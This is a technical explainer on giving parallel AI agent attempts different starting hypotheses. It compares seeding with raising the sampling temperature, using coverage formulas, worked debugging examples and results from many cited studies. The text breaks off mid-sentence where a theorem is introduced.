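# Giving parallel AI agents different starting hypotheses to widen a search

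## What does it mean to give parallel attempts different starting hypotheses?

Developers often run an AI system several times in parallel on the same problem and keep the best result. Because the same model reads the same prompt, the runs tend to resemble one another, and runs that repeat the same mistake add nothing. A common remedy is to give each run a different short text, such as a suspected cause, a line of research or a method to avoid, so that the runs differ from the start and not only by chance. Researchers have tried this on mathematics, programming, web search and machine-learning experiments. It has helped in some settings and made no difference in others.

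A first example comes from debugging Apache ZooKeeper, a program that keeps a group of servers in agreement about shared data. A bug called ZooKeeper-2845 let the servers end up with different data. A write reached server C, but servers A and B restarted before receiving it and formed a new majority without it. C then restarted too and replayed the write from its own disk log, so it held data that A and B lacked. The main fault is in the shutdown code, which keeps an old copy of the database in memory across a restart, but the bug report is mostly about leader election, the procedure by which the servers choose one server to coordinate the rest.

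In *DistDebug-Bench*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to name the faulty code behind 120 real bugs, including ZooKeeper-2845. On that bug, the agents often narrowed their search early to the directory that holds the election code. Their keyword searches then missed the right file, and they arrived at a coherent but wrong explanation. Such early commitment was common across the benchmark. Only 26 of the 124 runs that the researchers could trace ended with a diagnosis outside the first two source files the agent opened.

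Suppose a team assigns ten agents to this bug. If all ten receive the same prompt, most will probably start where the report points. A few may start elsewhere by chance, because repeated runs vary. Even GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, gave diagnoses of markedly different quality from one run to the next on 14 of the 120 bugs. Alternatively, the team could list five suspects (leader election, synchronisation between servers, snapshots, log replay and shutdown) and assign two agents to each. Two agents would then start in the right place, shutdown, whatever the report emphasises. The other eight would start in the wrong place, and the team would pay for all ten. The report's clues suggest only the first four suspects, though, so a team that listed only those would give every agent a false hypothesis.

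Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a guide to the company's coding agent, includes a sample prompt that has five agents investigate different explanations for why an app exits after one message. The guide's reason is that a single agent tends to find one plausible explanation and stop looking.

### Attempts, coverage and selection

An agent is a language model inside software that lets it act over many steps: it runs a command, opens a file or searches the web, reads the result and chooses the next step. One complete run at a problem is an attempt. Other names are in use, among them "rollout", "trajectory" and, in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, "trial". A seed is the text that one attempt receives and the others do not. (Programmers also use the word for the number that starts a random generator, which is a different thing.)

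Unseeded attempts receive only the problem, so differences between them come from sampling. The model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *DORA Explorer* (2026) points out that because temperature acts on tokens, two attempts can differ in wording and still take the same action. The convergence of separate attempts on a few approaches is called collapse.

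A verifier is anything that judges an attempt, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a measured score or another model. In best-of-n, a developer runs n attempts, scores them with a verifier and keeps the highest-scoring one. Self-consistency, or majority voting, uses no verifier and returns the most common final answer.

Coverage, usually written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

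$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.2, all k = 10 attempts fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. Coverage, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, is therefore about 89%.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average over many problems can mislead badly. Suppose a model also averages 20% on a benchmark, but solves half of the problems 40% of the time and never solves the other half. Ten attempts per problem would bring coverage to about 50%, and a thousand would barely improve on that. If agents nearly always begin in the wrong directory, the ZooKeeper bug belongs with the problems the model never solves. The attempts may be independent, but p for this problem and this prompt is close to zero, and more attempts don't change it. A seed changes the prompt, so it can raise or lower p.

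### Kinds of seed

Seeds differ in how much they settle in advance. For the ZooKeeper bug, they might read like this:

| Kind of seed | Sample line of prompt |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis to test | "The shutdown code may be keeping old data in memory. Look for evidence for and against." |
| Research direction | "Start from what happens when a server stops and restarts." |
| Constraint | "Do not look for the cause in the election code." |
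| Role or framing | "You are the engineer responsible for data storage." |
| Prescribed first action | "First list every place where the program clears the in-memory database." |

A hypothesis is the most definite kind of starting point, and the agent can check it and find it false. A research direction commits the agent to less. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel on the open problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The researchers gave each copy a deliberately vague starting point. One copy was told to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was told to think about reweighting the training data. In a comparison run without these starting points, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

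Constraints often concern style or method. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, drew on a list of coding instructions, one of which asks for a functional style "avoiding mutable state and side effects". Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, built the constraint from earlier output. Their system wrote one plan, then had to write another "different from the above plans", and so on until each team of agents had its own. A constraint can also rule out the answer. An agent that obeyed the constraint in the table would avoid the trap in ZooKeeper-2845, but it would probably miss a second faulty block, six lines long, which the benchmark's detailed label places in the same directory as the election code.

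Roles are the loosest kind of starting hypothesis. In Wang and colleagues' list, the model acts as an "innovator", a "perfectionist" or a "pragmatist". None of these roles is specific to a particular problem. Other roles specify how the agent works. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing faults in autonomous heavy vehicles. One agent reconstructs the timeline of the incident, another probes alternative explanations, another traces the code and another inspects recent changes to it. All work from the same neutral record of the incident. A further agent, the "seed evaluator", is dedicated to the suspected cause and runs only when the fault ticket names one.

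Roles can also divide up a job, which is easy to confuse with seeding. For example, Anthropic suggests having three agents review a code change, one each for security, performance and test coverage, and a lead agent combine their reports. Seeded attempts are alternatives to one another, so someone who launches ten at the same bug expects to discard most of the results.

Prescribing an agent's first action leaves it free to choose every later step. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (Murali, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. On a question about a NASA award number, four attempts without a prescribed first query opened with nearly the same search, retrieved the same wrong number from a different paper, and used up their budget without finding the right record. To avoid this, the researchers had the model write sixteen candidate queries together,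 used a selection rule to pick four with little wording in common, and started each attempt from one of them. Early steps can matter as much in debugging. On another ZooKeeper bug in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, successful and failed runs alike opened the crucial log file early. The successful runs searched it for "Exception", while the failed runs looked at particular line numbers or searched for messages about elections and missed the error that explained the bug.

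### Different models, and debate

Variety can also come from running different models on the same prompt. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) tested this on GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants. Four attempts by GPT-4.1 reached a coverage of 69.1%. One attempt each by GPT-4.1 and three other models reached 74.6%, although each of the other three scored lower than GPT-4.1 when working alone. The gap is about nine questions out of 165, so it is suggestive at best. Seeding keeps the same model and changes only the text, which makes it easy to produce many variants, but all of them will share any gap in the model's knowledge. A developer can also combine the two methods.

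Debate is a different technique, in which agents read one another's answers and revise their own. Anthropic's five-agent prompt combines it with seeding, since the agents start from different hypotheses and then try to disprove one another's. The guide calls the debate "the key mechanism", but theoretical work suggests otherwise. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value, so another round of debate does not change the agents' accuracy on average. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) draws the implication for seeding that the first answers determine the chance of success, and that a more varied set is more likely to contain a correct answer before debate begins.

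If that is right, most of the benefit of Anthropic's recipe comes from the five hypotheses and little from the debate. But agents in the model learn only from each other's answers. An agent hunting a bug can respond to a challenge by opening another file or running a test, which gives it new evidence, so the theory may not apply. Anthropic offers no measurements that would settle this.

### What the value of a seed depends on

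Whether seeded attempts find more solutions than the same number of unseeded ones depends on how much variety the seeds add, how much a wrong seed harms the attempt that receives it, and whether anyone can recognise the right result afterwards.

Some seeds add almost no variety. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, write 100 solutions under each of several kinds of seed for a benchmark of short Python exercises. Unseeded programs had an average similarity of 0.215, measured by word overlap. Roles lowered similarity only to 0.206 and raised coverage only from 82.1% to 82.6%. Coding instructions lowered similarity to 0.163 and raised coverage to 89.9%. Lines from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", included as a control, improved neither.

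Word overlap is a crude measure of similarity, though, because two programs can use different words for the same idea. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the nine-agent experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven families of method and tracked how evenly the agents spread across them. This captures differences in approach better, but even real differences can be useless. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for deliberately different plans did no better than planning repeatedly at a high temperature. They suspect the planner added unnecessary steps to its later plans just to make them different.

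A false hypothesis is much like bad advice from a user. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such advice by adding a plausible but wrong suggestion, typically of the form "I think the issue is in...", to existing benchmark tasks while leaving the task descriptions intact. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 67.9% to 61.7%. Seeds may well do less damage, because they can be presented as something to test, whereas these suggestions were presented as confident advice. Still, eight of the ten ZooKeeper agents would start with a wrong hypothesis. Dilution is the loss from using attempts on seeds that do not lead to a solution, and it is smaller when agents abandon a bad lead quickly.

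Coverage sets the most a user can gain from parallel attempts, and how much they actually gain depends on the verifier. If the task is to write a function and a thorough test suite exists, one correct attempt in ten is enough. Diagnosis is harder because there is often no easy pass-or-fail check on whether a piece of code is the true cause, as Jiang and colleagues note. The ten seeded agents could return five coherent explanations of the same bug. Majority voting would not help if each pair blamed its own suspect, because the shutdown code would get two votes out of ten, the same as every other candidate.

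## How much variety does raising the temperature buy?

The easiest way to make attempts differ is to raise the temperature and leave the prompt unchanged, because nobody has to think of hypotheses. Seeding attempts with different hypotheses is worth the extra effort only if it works better than raising the temperature.

### What the setting does

At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, after dividing each one by the temperature T:

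$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose a debugging agent has written "The bug is probably in the" and only three continuations are possible:

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "election" | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| "snapshot" | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| "shutdown" | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% |

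Raising the temperature increases the chance that at least one of ten attempts names the shutdown code from 15% to 61%, but it never changes the ranking. "Election" remains the most likely choice at every temperature, and at T = 0 the model always picks it.

Raising the temperature also makes errors more likely, because it affects every token, including those where only one choice is right. Suppose each step of a 300-token program offers one correct token and one fatal one, and the fatal one has a probability of 0.1% at T = 1. About 74% of programs then contain no fatal token. At T = 2 the fatal token's probability is about 3% at each step, and fewer than one program in 10,000 avoids it. This example exaggerates the damage, since real models can recover from some errors, but it shows why you can't just keep raising the temperature.

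### Different words, same method

A competition problem shows that a change of wording may mean little. It asks how many different towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One method puts the leftover cube on top, which matches each tower with exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so the answer is 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260. Another separately counts the towers that leave out a red, a blue or a green cube, then adds the counts to get 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260.

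*Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the strategies that models find for this problem and 79 others. One GPT-5.4 solution starts from all 6,561 colourings of the tower and subtracts those that use too many cubes of one colour. The coders put it in the same family as the three-case count, which is debatable because the two look quite different. But the nine-cube argument is clearly a different strategy, and rewording or reordering the three cases brings an attempt no closer to it.

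Sampling tends to produce this kind of rewording because most token choices are between phrasings of the same idea. A model that strongly favours one approach can begin it in hundreds of ways, and a higher temperature makes unusual phrasings of that approach more likely, along with unusual approaches. Each token also depends on the text before it, so an odd opening word can still lead back to the usual plan.

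Automatic measures of variety often fail to distinguish a new approach from new phrasing. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach, then compared their answers with two common measures, one based on shared word pairs and the other on distance between embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning). In one example, two solutions both used the discriminant of a quadratic but differed in their algebra, while a third used another method in similar notation. Both measures rated the two discriminant solutions as less alike than a pair that used different methods. Small rewrites, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, were enough to make solutions with the same approach score as more different than solutions with different approaches.

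*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) compared temperature with prompting more directly. It took five responses per prompt from each of five models, at low, medium and high temperatures. At their default temperature, models asked for a metaphor involving time kept using rivers. On maths problems, asking for "different" responses did not produce different strategies, but asking for a different problem-solving strategy each time produced about two or three strategies in five solutions. Other models judged whether the strategies differed, because the human annotators didn't know enough mathematics. On factual questions with a single right answer, higher temperatures produced about two different answers in five responses, so the extra variety consisted of errors.

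Repeating a request also brings diminishing returns. Yang and colleagues asked four frontier models for multiple strategies on problems for which a competition mathematics forum had 217 strategies in total. All four models solved at least 95% of the problems when asked for one solution, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only 184 distinct valid strategies, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave about 150 each, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 110. This comparison is harsh because it sets one response against a whole community's work, and the models also found 50 valid strategies that the forum lacked. Reruns on 20 problems give better evidence. Three runs of the strongest model recovered 39 of the 55 known strategies, and later runs added less and less. The runs used the providers' default settings, so they don't show what a higher temperature would have added.

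### How training narrows the range, and sometimes widens it

Part of the sameness comes from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If one approach succeeds most often at the start, training can favor it so much that the model rarely tries others that also work.

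Lee and colleagues counted the distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions to the same problem from two small Qwen2.5 models. GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, cut the average from 2.30 to 1.79 in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 1.96 to 1.76 in the 7-billion one. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts still rose, from 60.3% to 64.4% in the smaller model and from 66.5% to 71.7% in the larger. So fewer approaches need not mean fewer solved problems, at least with 32 attempts. Training methods designed to preserve diversity maintained the measure they rewarded, such as embedding distance or the number of distinct equations, but still left fewer approaches than the model had before that training.

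With larger budgets, training can either raise or lower coverage. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen and Gemma models on 48,000 maths problems. Training most often raised the success rate on a single attempt and lowered coverage at 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training instead raised both single-attempt success, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and coverage at 1,024 attempts, from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of Qwen's coverage change on a programming benchmark.

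After training, the average number of distinct strategies that Cheng and colleagues counted per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 across 240 questions. On one programming problem, the original model used three strategies in 16 responses, while the trained model used binary search in all 16. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses followed a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 responses to the same question. Those strategies may not be new, since 16 samples can easily miss a rare one.

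Cheng and colleagues explain the two outcomes with a model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. In the limiting case they analyse, training adds no new strategies and keeps only those with the most support from related training problems, in their original proportions. Suppose the untrained model picks strategy A 90% of the time, B 8% and C 2%, and only C solves a certain problem. If training keeps only A and B, C disappears and more attempts won't solve the problem. If training keeps only B and C, C's share rises to 20%, and coverage with ten attempts rises from 18% to 89%.

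Raising the temperature cannot restore a strategy whose probability is zero, and raising it enough to restore a very rare one causes more errors everywhere else. It is unclear how often training removes strategies this thoroughly. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues found that meaningful variety does not necessarily collapse during post-training, although earlier work found that token choices become less random.

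### One temperature or several?

If different problems suit different temperatures, a developer could spread the attempts across several. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) argued for this in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, using four Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They drew 1,024 samples per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one sample at zero. Together, these samples solved 7.3 percentage points more questions than 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.6, averaged over five benchmarks.

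The pooled samples used about twelve times as much computation, which alone could explain the gain. To check, Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 samples from one model at a single temperature, 0.7, on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition. After GPT-5 filtered out correct answers reached by guessing, these samples solved no problems that the first 1,024 had not. Mixing temperatures solved two more problems, a gain of 6.67 points. This supports mixing temperatures, but the evidence comes from one model, one small benchmark and one fixed temperature.

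Their case study, on the number of zeros of sin(7π sin 5x) between 0 and 2π, is weaker. The model found the right method in 2 of 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and in none of 1,024 at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both settings, all 1,024 samples at 0.9 would still fail about 14% of the time. Some questions that appear solvable at only one temperature may have been solved there by chance.

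Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, studied the same issue with far more data per question. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B on programming problems (LiveCodeBench), mathematics (MATH-500) and multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe (Hi-ToM). They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, and graded them automatically.

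For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak as temperature rose. The model always solved some questions at temperature zero and solved them less reliably above it. It always failed the others at zero, did best at some positive temperature, and then got worse. The smoothed curves used in later calculations are not evidence for this pattern, because the smoothing procedure allows only one peak, but the team reports that few questions did not fit the pattern.

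Harder questions had narrower ranges of efficient temperatures, and those ranges overlapped less. Orly and colleagues counted a temperature as efficient for a question if it gave at least half the question's best success rate. On MATH-500, one temperature was efficient for all of the easiest questions. Among the hardest groups, the share of questions for which a single temperature could be efficient fell as low as one-third to two-thirds, depending on the model. On Hi-ToM, that share never fell below 83%.

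They then calculated the best possible division of a given number of attempts among the temperatures. At some budgets, the best mix was about 10% ahead of any temperature held fixed across all budgets. Most of that advantage disappeared once they allowed the single temperature to depend on the number of attempts. Mistral's coverage on LiveCodeBench shows how:

| Attempts | T = 0.3 | T = 1.0 | Best single temperature | Equal spread over 16 temperatures | Best mix |
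|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 14.3% | 18.6% (T = 0.3) | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| 16 | 38.0% | 46.6% | 47.5% (T = 0.8) | 41.9% | 47.5% |
| 128 | 55.3% | 73.9% | 74.4% (T = 0.9) | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 66.0% | 89.1% | 89.1% (T = 1.0) | 83.3% | 89.1% |

A temperature of 0.3 scores best with one attempt but falls 23 points behind the best setting with 512 attempts. Reliability is all that counts in a single attempt, but over hundreds of attempts almost any temperature will solve the easy questions, so the score depends on occasionally solving a hard one. In these rows, the best mix of temperatures does not visibly improve on a well-chosen single temperature.

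Orly and colleagues give two reasons why mixing gains so little. Suppose two equally hard questions have different ideal temperatures. Dividing k attempts between those temperatures gives each question only k/2 good attempts. If success rates are low and each ideal temperature is useless for the other question, the division beats a compromise temperature only when

$$P_{\text{ideal}} > 2\,P_{\text{compromise}}$$

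where the two terms are the success rates of a single attempt. As the efficient ranges mostly overlap, a compromise that keeps at least half the ideal rate usually exists.

The other reason is that, for any given number of attempts, temperature affects the outcome of only a few questions. With 100 attempts, the model is very likely to solve a question that it gets right half the time, at most temperatures, and very unlikely to solve one that it gets right once in 100,000 attempts. Temperature matters mainly for questions that need roughly 100 attempts. Questions of similar difficulty tend to share good temperatures, so one setting can serve most of them.

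The results do not rule out that mixing temperatures helps on the hardest questions. Orly and colleagues left out every question whose best success rate was below 0.1%, although a question just under that cutoff is still more likely than not to be solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues expect mixing to help on such questions. The equal spread in the table also includes temperatures up to 2.0, at which Mistral solved almost nothing, whereas Wu and colleagues stopped at 1.2. On Hi-ToM the best temperatures were as high as 3.0, for Qwen3-8B, but each question has 15 options, so some of the benefit may come from more random guessing. All the models were small by current standards, and none worked as an agent over many steps.

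Still, the two studies are fairly consistent. Wu and colleagues compared their mixture with a default temperature not tuned for 1,024 attempts. When Orly and colleagues gave both methods the same number of attempts, the best single temperature beat an equal spread across temperatures in nearly every comparison.

### A fair baseline for seeding

The same mistake can make seeding look better than it is. If a researcher runs unseeded attempts at the temperature that works best for a single answer, those attempts will score lower than they could, and any method that adds variety will look good by comparison. In the table above, the wrong temperature lowers the score by 9.5 points at 16 attempts, which is more than the 7.8 points that coding instructions added in Wang and colleagues' test on short Python exercises. An effect of this size can therefore come from temperature alone, though this does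 not mean that their baseline was badly tuned.

A fair unseeded baseline uses the same model, tools, verifier and total compute as the seeded attempts, with a temperature tuned for the number of attempts it makes. The total should include the compute used to write the seeds. If drafting the hypotheses takes as much compute as two attempts, the baseline should get two more attempts. The temperature of the seeded attempts should be tuned too, because seeds already supply some variety and may work best at a lower temperature.

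The tuning should use separate problems, but they need not match the real ones closely. Orly and colleagues chose temperatures for Mistral on programming questions after deliberately distorting the balance of easy and hard ones. Even with heavy distortion, about 90% of the choices lost less than a tenth of the coverage on the original questions, though the choice was less dependable with only four attempts. A temperature chosen for one model may not suit another. Jain and colleagues used temperatures up to 2.0 for GPT-4o and 1.0 for Claude 4 Sonnet, in line with each provider's limits.

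Where tuning is impractical, spreading attempts equally over plausible temperatures is a reasonable substitute. For Mistral at 16 attempts, this reached 41.9% coverage, between the results for the badly chosen temperature and the best one. If a set of seeds brought coverage in that test to 44%, seeding would appear to gain six points over unseeded attempts at a temperature of 0.3, but it would be 3.5 points worse than unseeded attempts at 0.8.

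## When should different hypotheses beat repeated sampling in principle?

Seeding beats a well-tuned baseline only if the attempts with good seeds gain more than the attempts with bad seeds lose. We can calculate this exactly for a single problem if we assume that attempts are independent and use the same amount of compute, and that the verifier recognises every correct result.

### The condition

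Suppose k attempts are shared evenly over M seeds, so that each seed gets k/M of them. If an attempt with seed j succeeds with probability p_j, the chance that all k attempts fail is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{M}(1-p_j)^{k/M}$$

Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, simplify this by taking logarithms. They define the yield of a seed as

$$L_j = -\ln(1-p_j)$$

The chance that every seeded attempt fails is then e^(−k × mean yield). If an unseeded attempt succeeds with probability p_0 and has yield L_0, the chance that k unseeded attempts all fail is e^(−k × L_0). Seeding therefore gives higher coverage exactly when

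$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L_j > L_0$$

At low success rates, the yield almost equals the success rate. For example, a 2% success rate gives a yield of 0.020. The yield grows faster at higher success rates, reaching 0.69 at 50% and 2.3 at 90%. One attempt that succeeds half the time is about as likely to succeed as 34 attempts that each succeed 2% of the time, because the chance that all 34 fail is 0.98^34, or about 0.5.

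Because of that climb, seeding can raise coverage even when it lowers the average success rate. Suppose unseeded attempts succeed 20% of the time, while one seed succeeds 38% of the time and another never does. Ten attempts split evenly between the two seeds average only 19% success but reach 90.8% coverage, against 89.3% for ten unseeded attempts. Correct answers after the first add nothing to coverage, and the seeded attempts produce fewer of them on average.

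The condition does not include the number of attempts, so on a single problem a bigger budget never changes which method is better. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, makes the same point about temperature, crediting earlier work. For one problem, the best temperature is the one with the highest success rate on a single attempt. Variety alone does not help here, so ten similar attempts that each succeed half the time beat ten very different ones that each succeed a tenth of the time.

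### Three cases

Take the ten ZooKeeper agents again, with five suspects and two agents on each. The success rates below are invented.

| Case | One unseeded attempt | One seeded attempt | Unseeded yield | Mean seeded yield | Ten unseeded | Ten seeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2% | 50% with the right seed, 0% with the other four | 0.020 | 0.139 | 18% | 75% |
| Easy | 50% | 60% with the right seed, 10% with the other four | 0.693 | 0.268 | 99.9% | 93% |
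| Truth not on the list | 2% | 0.5% with every seed | 0.020 | 0.005 | 18% | 5% |

In the hard case, only the two agents with the right seed can succeed, and both fail a quarter of the time. Seeding still quadruples coverage, because unseeded agents rarely try the right approach. Real problems can be this lopsided. *GuidedSampling* (Handa, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a maths problem on which 892 of 1,000 unseeded attempts relied on the same inequality, which led them to a wrong answer.

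In the easy case, the right seed helps, but eight of the ten agents drop from a 50% chance of success to 10%. Seeding also could have added almost nothing, since ten unseeded agents would all fail only about once in a thousand runs. In the third case, every seed points away from the answer, and seeding cuts coverage by nearly three-quarters.

Although the budget cannot change the verdict on one problem, it can change the verdict on a benchmark. Suppose a tenth of the problems are like the hard case and the rest like the easy one:

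| Attempts per problem | Unseeded coverage | Seeded coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.1% | 71.4% |
| 10 | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| 20 | 93.3% | 98.9% |

As with temperature, the score depends on the easy problems when there are few attempts and on the hard ones when there are many. Two researchers could therefore test the same seeds on the same benchmark and reach opposite conclusions because they used different numbers of attempts.

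*Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (2026) tests BASIN, a method for steering a model's search away from the few strategies it keeps returning to. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. BASIN raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 21 percentage points on the third of problems where ordinary search had concentrated most on a few strategies, but lowered it by 10 points on the third where search had concentrated least. On murder-mystery puzzles, the middle third gained most. A likely reason is that concentration does no harm when the favoured strategy is correct. The similarity of unseeded attempts is therefore only a rough guide to L_0.

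Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, found a similar split between models. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so the verifier is close to perfect. Burton gave each model 16 attempts per theorem, either all unseeded or nearly all seeded with a prescribed opening move or a hint. Seeding raised the number of theorems DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL solved from 38 to 55 out of 244, and the average gain over three repeats was about 12. Goedel-Prover solved 10 fewer theorems on average with the same seeds.

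Theorems that other provers usually solved without seeds accounted for 15 of the first model's net gain of 17. This resembles the hard case, in which a workable opening exists but the model isn't trying it. The seeds gained nothing on 117 theorems that the other provers had never solved without seeds. The right opening may have been missing from the list, though Burton suspects that some of these theorems are misstated. Burton ran every condition at a temperature of 0.6, so a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap.

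### Dilution, and how one good seed makes up for several bad ones

Adding a seed raises coverage only if its yield is above the mean of the seeds already in use. A below-average seed lowers coverage through dilution, taking attempts away from better seeds, even when it is better than no seed at all. In the hard case, ten attempts with the right seed would reach 99.9% coverage, but splitting them evenly between that seed and four useless ones lowers coverage to 75%.

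The right seed can still carry the others if its yield is high enough. When one seed works and the rest never do, seeding wins if L_1 is greater than M × L_0, which is the same as

$$p_1 > 1-(1-p_0)^M$$

In other words, one attempt with the right seed must succeed more often than a batch of M unseeded attempts. With five seeds, the requirement looks like this:

| Success rate of an unseeded attempt | Success rate the right seed must exceed |
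|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 97% |

A modestly helpful hint can make up for four useless ones on a hard problem, but hardly any hint could do so on a problem that the model already solves half the time. On the hard problem, the right hint, one that gives the model a 50% chance of success, could make up for as many as 33 useless ones, given enough attempts to try them all.

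Handa and colleagues derive a similar rule for seeds that a model draws at random. If irrelevant seeds never work, seeding beats repeated sampling only if the chance of drawing a relevant seed, multiplied by the factor by which that seed raises the success rate, exceeds one. If a model draws a relevant seed one time in five, the seed must raise the success rate more than fivefold. In the hard case, a relevant seed raises it 25-fold.

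Dividing attempts evenly among the seeds is better than drawing a seed at random for each attempt. Random draws would reach 65% in the hard case instead of 75%, partly because about one time in nine no attempt would get the right seed.

Dilution favours a short list only when you can tell which seeds are good. If you know which seed is best, the best plan is to give it every attempt. If you can't tell the five seeds apart, picking one at random and giving it all ten attempts reaches 20% in the hard case. Splitting the attempts between two random seeds reaches 39%, and using all five reaches 75%. Labiad and colleagues found the same pattern in practice: coverage rose as they spread a fixed budget over more seeds, from one to ten. A longer list starts to hurt when the later seeds are predictably worse than the earlier ones, which may happen once the plausible ideas run out.

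A developer could also start by dividing attempts evenly among the seeds, then shift attempts towards those that look promising. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) models a similar plan, in which some attempts look for distinct approaches and the rest refine the most promising one. The developer needs some sign of which seeds are promising before any attempt succeeds, such as a partial test score. If the verifier reports only pass or fail and every seed has failed once, the developer has no reason to prefer any of them.

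### Keeping some attempts unseeded

A hedge is to leave five attempts unseeded and give the other five one seed each:

| Case | Ten unseeded | Five unseeded, five seeded | Ten seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 18% | 55% | 75% |
| Easy | 99.9% | 99% | 93% |
| Truth not on the list | 18% | 12% | 5% |

In the easy case, hedging by leaving half the attempts unseeded recovers almost everything that seeding lost, because five attempts with a 50% chance of success each already reach 97% coverage. The hedge helps less when the correct hypothesis is not on the list. At low success rates, coverage is roughly proportional to the number of attempts, so half as many unseeded attempts provide about half the coverage. In the hard case, the hedge lowers coverage by 20 points.

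On any one problem, the hedge's coverage falls between that of the other two strategies, so someone who knew which case applied would never choose it. If all three cases were equally common, average coverage would be 45% with no seeds, 55% with the hedge and 58% with seeds throughout. The hedge would then avoid the worst losses, but its average coverage would be 3 percentage points lower than with seeds throughout.

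Suppose instead that a team knows its bug is hard but doesn't know whether the true cause is on its list. With these numbers, leaving all ten attempts unseeded is the best of the three options if the list has less than about a 15% chance of containing the cause. The hedge is best between 15% and 26%, and seeding all ten is best above that. The hedge would be best over a wider range if the right seed were more reliable, because one attempt with it would then usually be enough. If that seed succeeded 90% of the time, the range would be about 8% to 46%. The range would also be wider if some of the team's bugs were easy.

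Mixing can also beat both pure strategies when different problems need different treatment. *Scaling LLM Inference with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two problems and two settings. Each setting solves one problem 10% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Ten attempts with either setting alone average 37.3% coverage, while five with each average 43.8%. Jeong proves that, for any two kinds of attempt, some mix beats both pure strategies on average if and only if switching a single attempt to the other kind would improve each pure strategy.

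But an even mix can do worse than the best single setting. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues spread eight attempts per problem evenly over several models and temperatures. This beat the best single setting by 16 points on coding problems but lost to it by 6 points on a broader set of tasks. A division of attempts learned from separate training problems beat both the even mix and the best single setting.

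With a reliable verifier, a developer could run the five unseeded attempts first and use the seeds only if all five fail. Coverage would be the same as running both sets at once, and in the easy case the seeds would be needed only about 3% of the time, but hard problems would take longer.

### A theorem in favour of variety

Wang and colleagues, who tested roles and coding instructions on short Python exercises, also offer a general proof that varied prompts improve best-of-n. In their model, each attempt draws its seed at random. The proof depends on two hypotheses:

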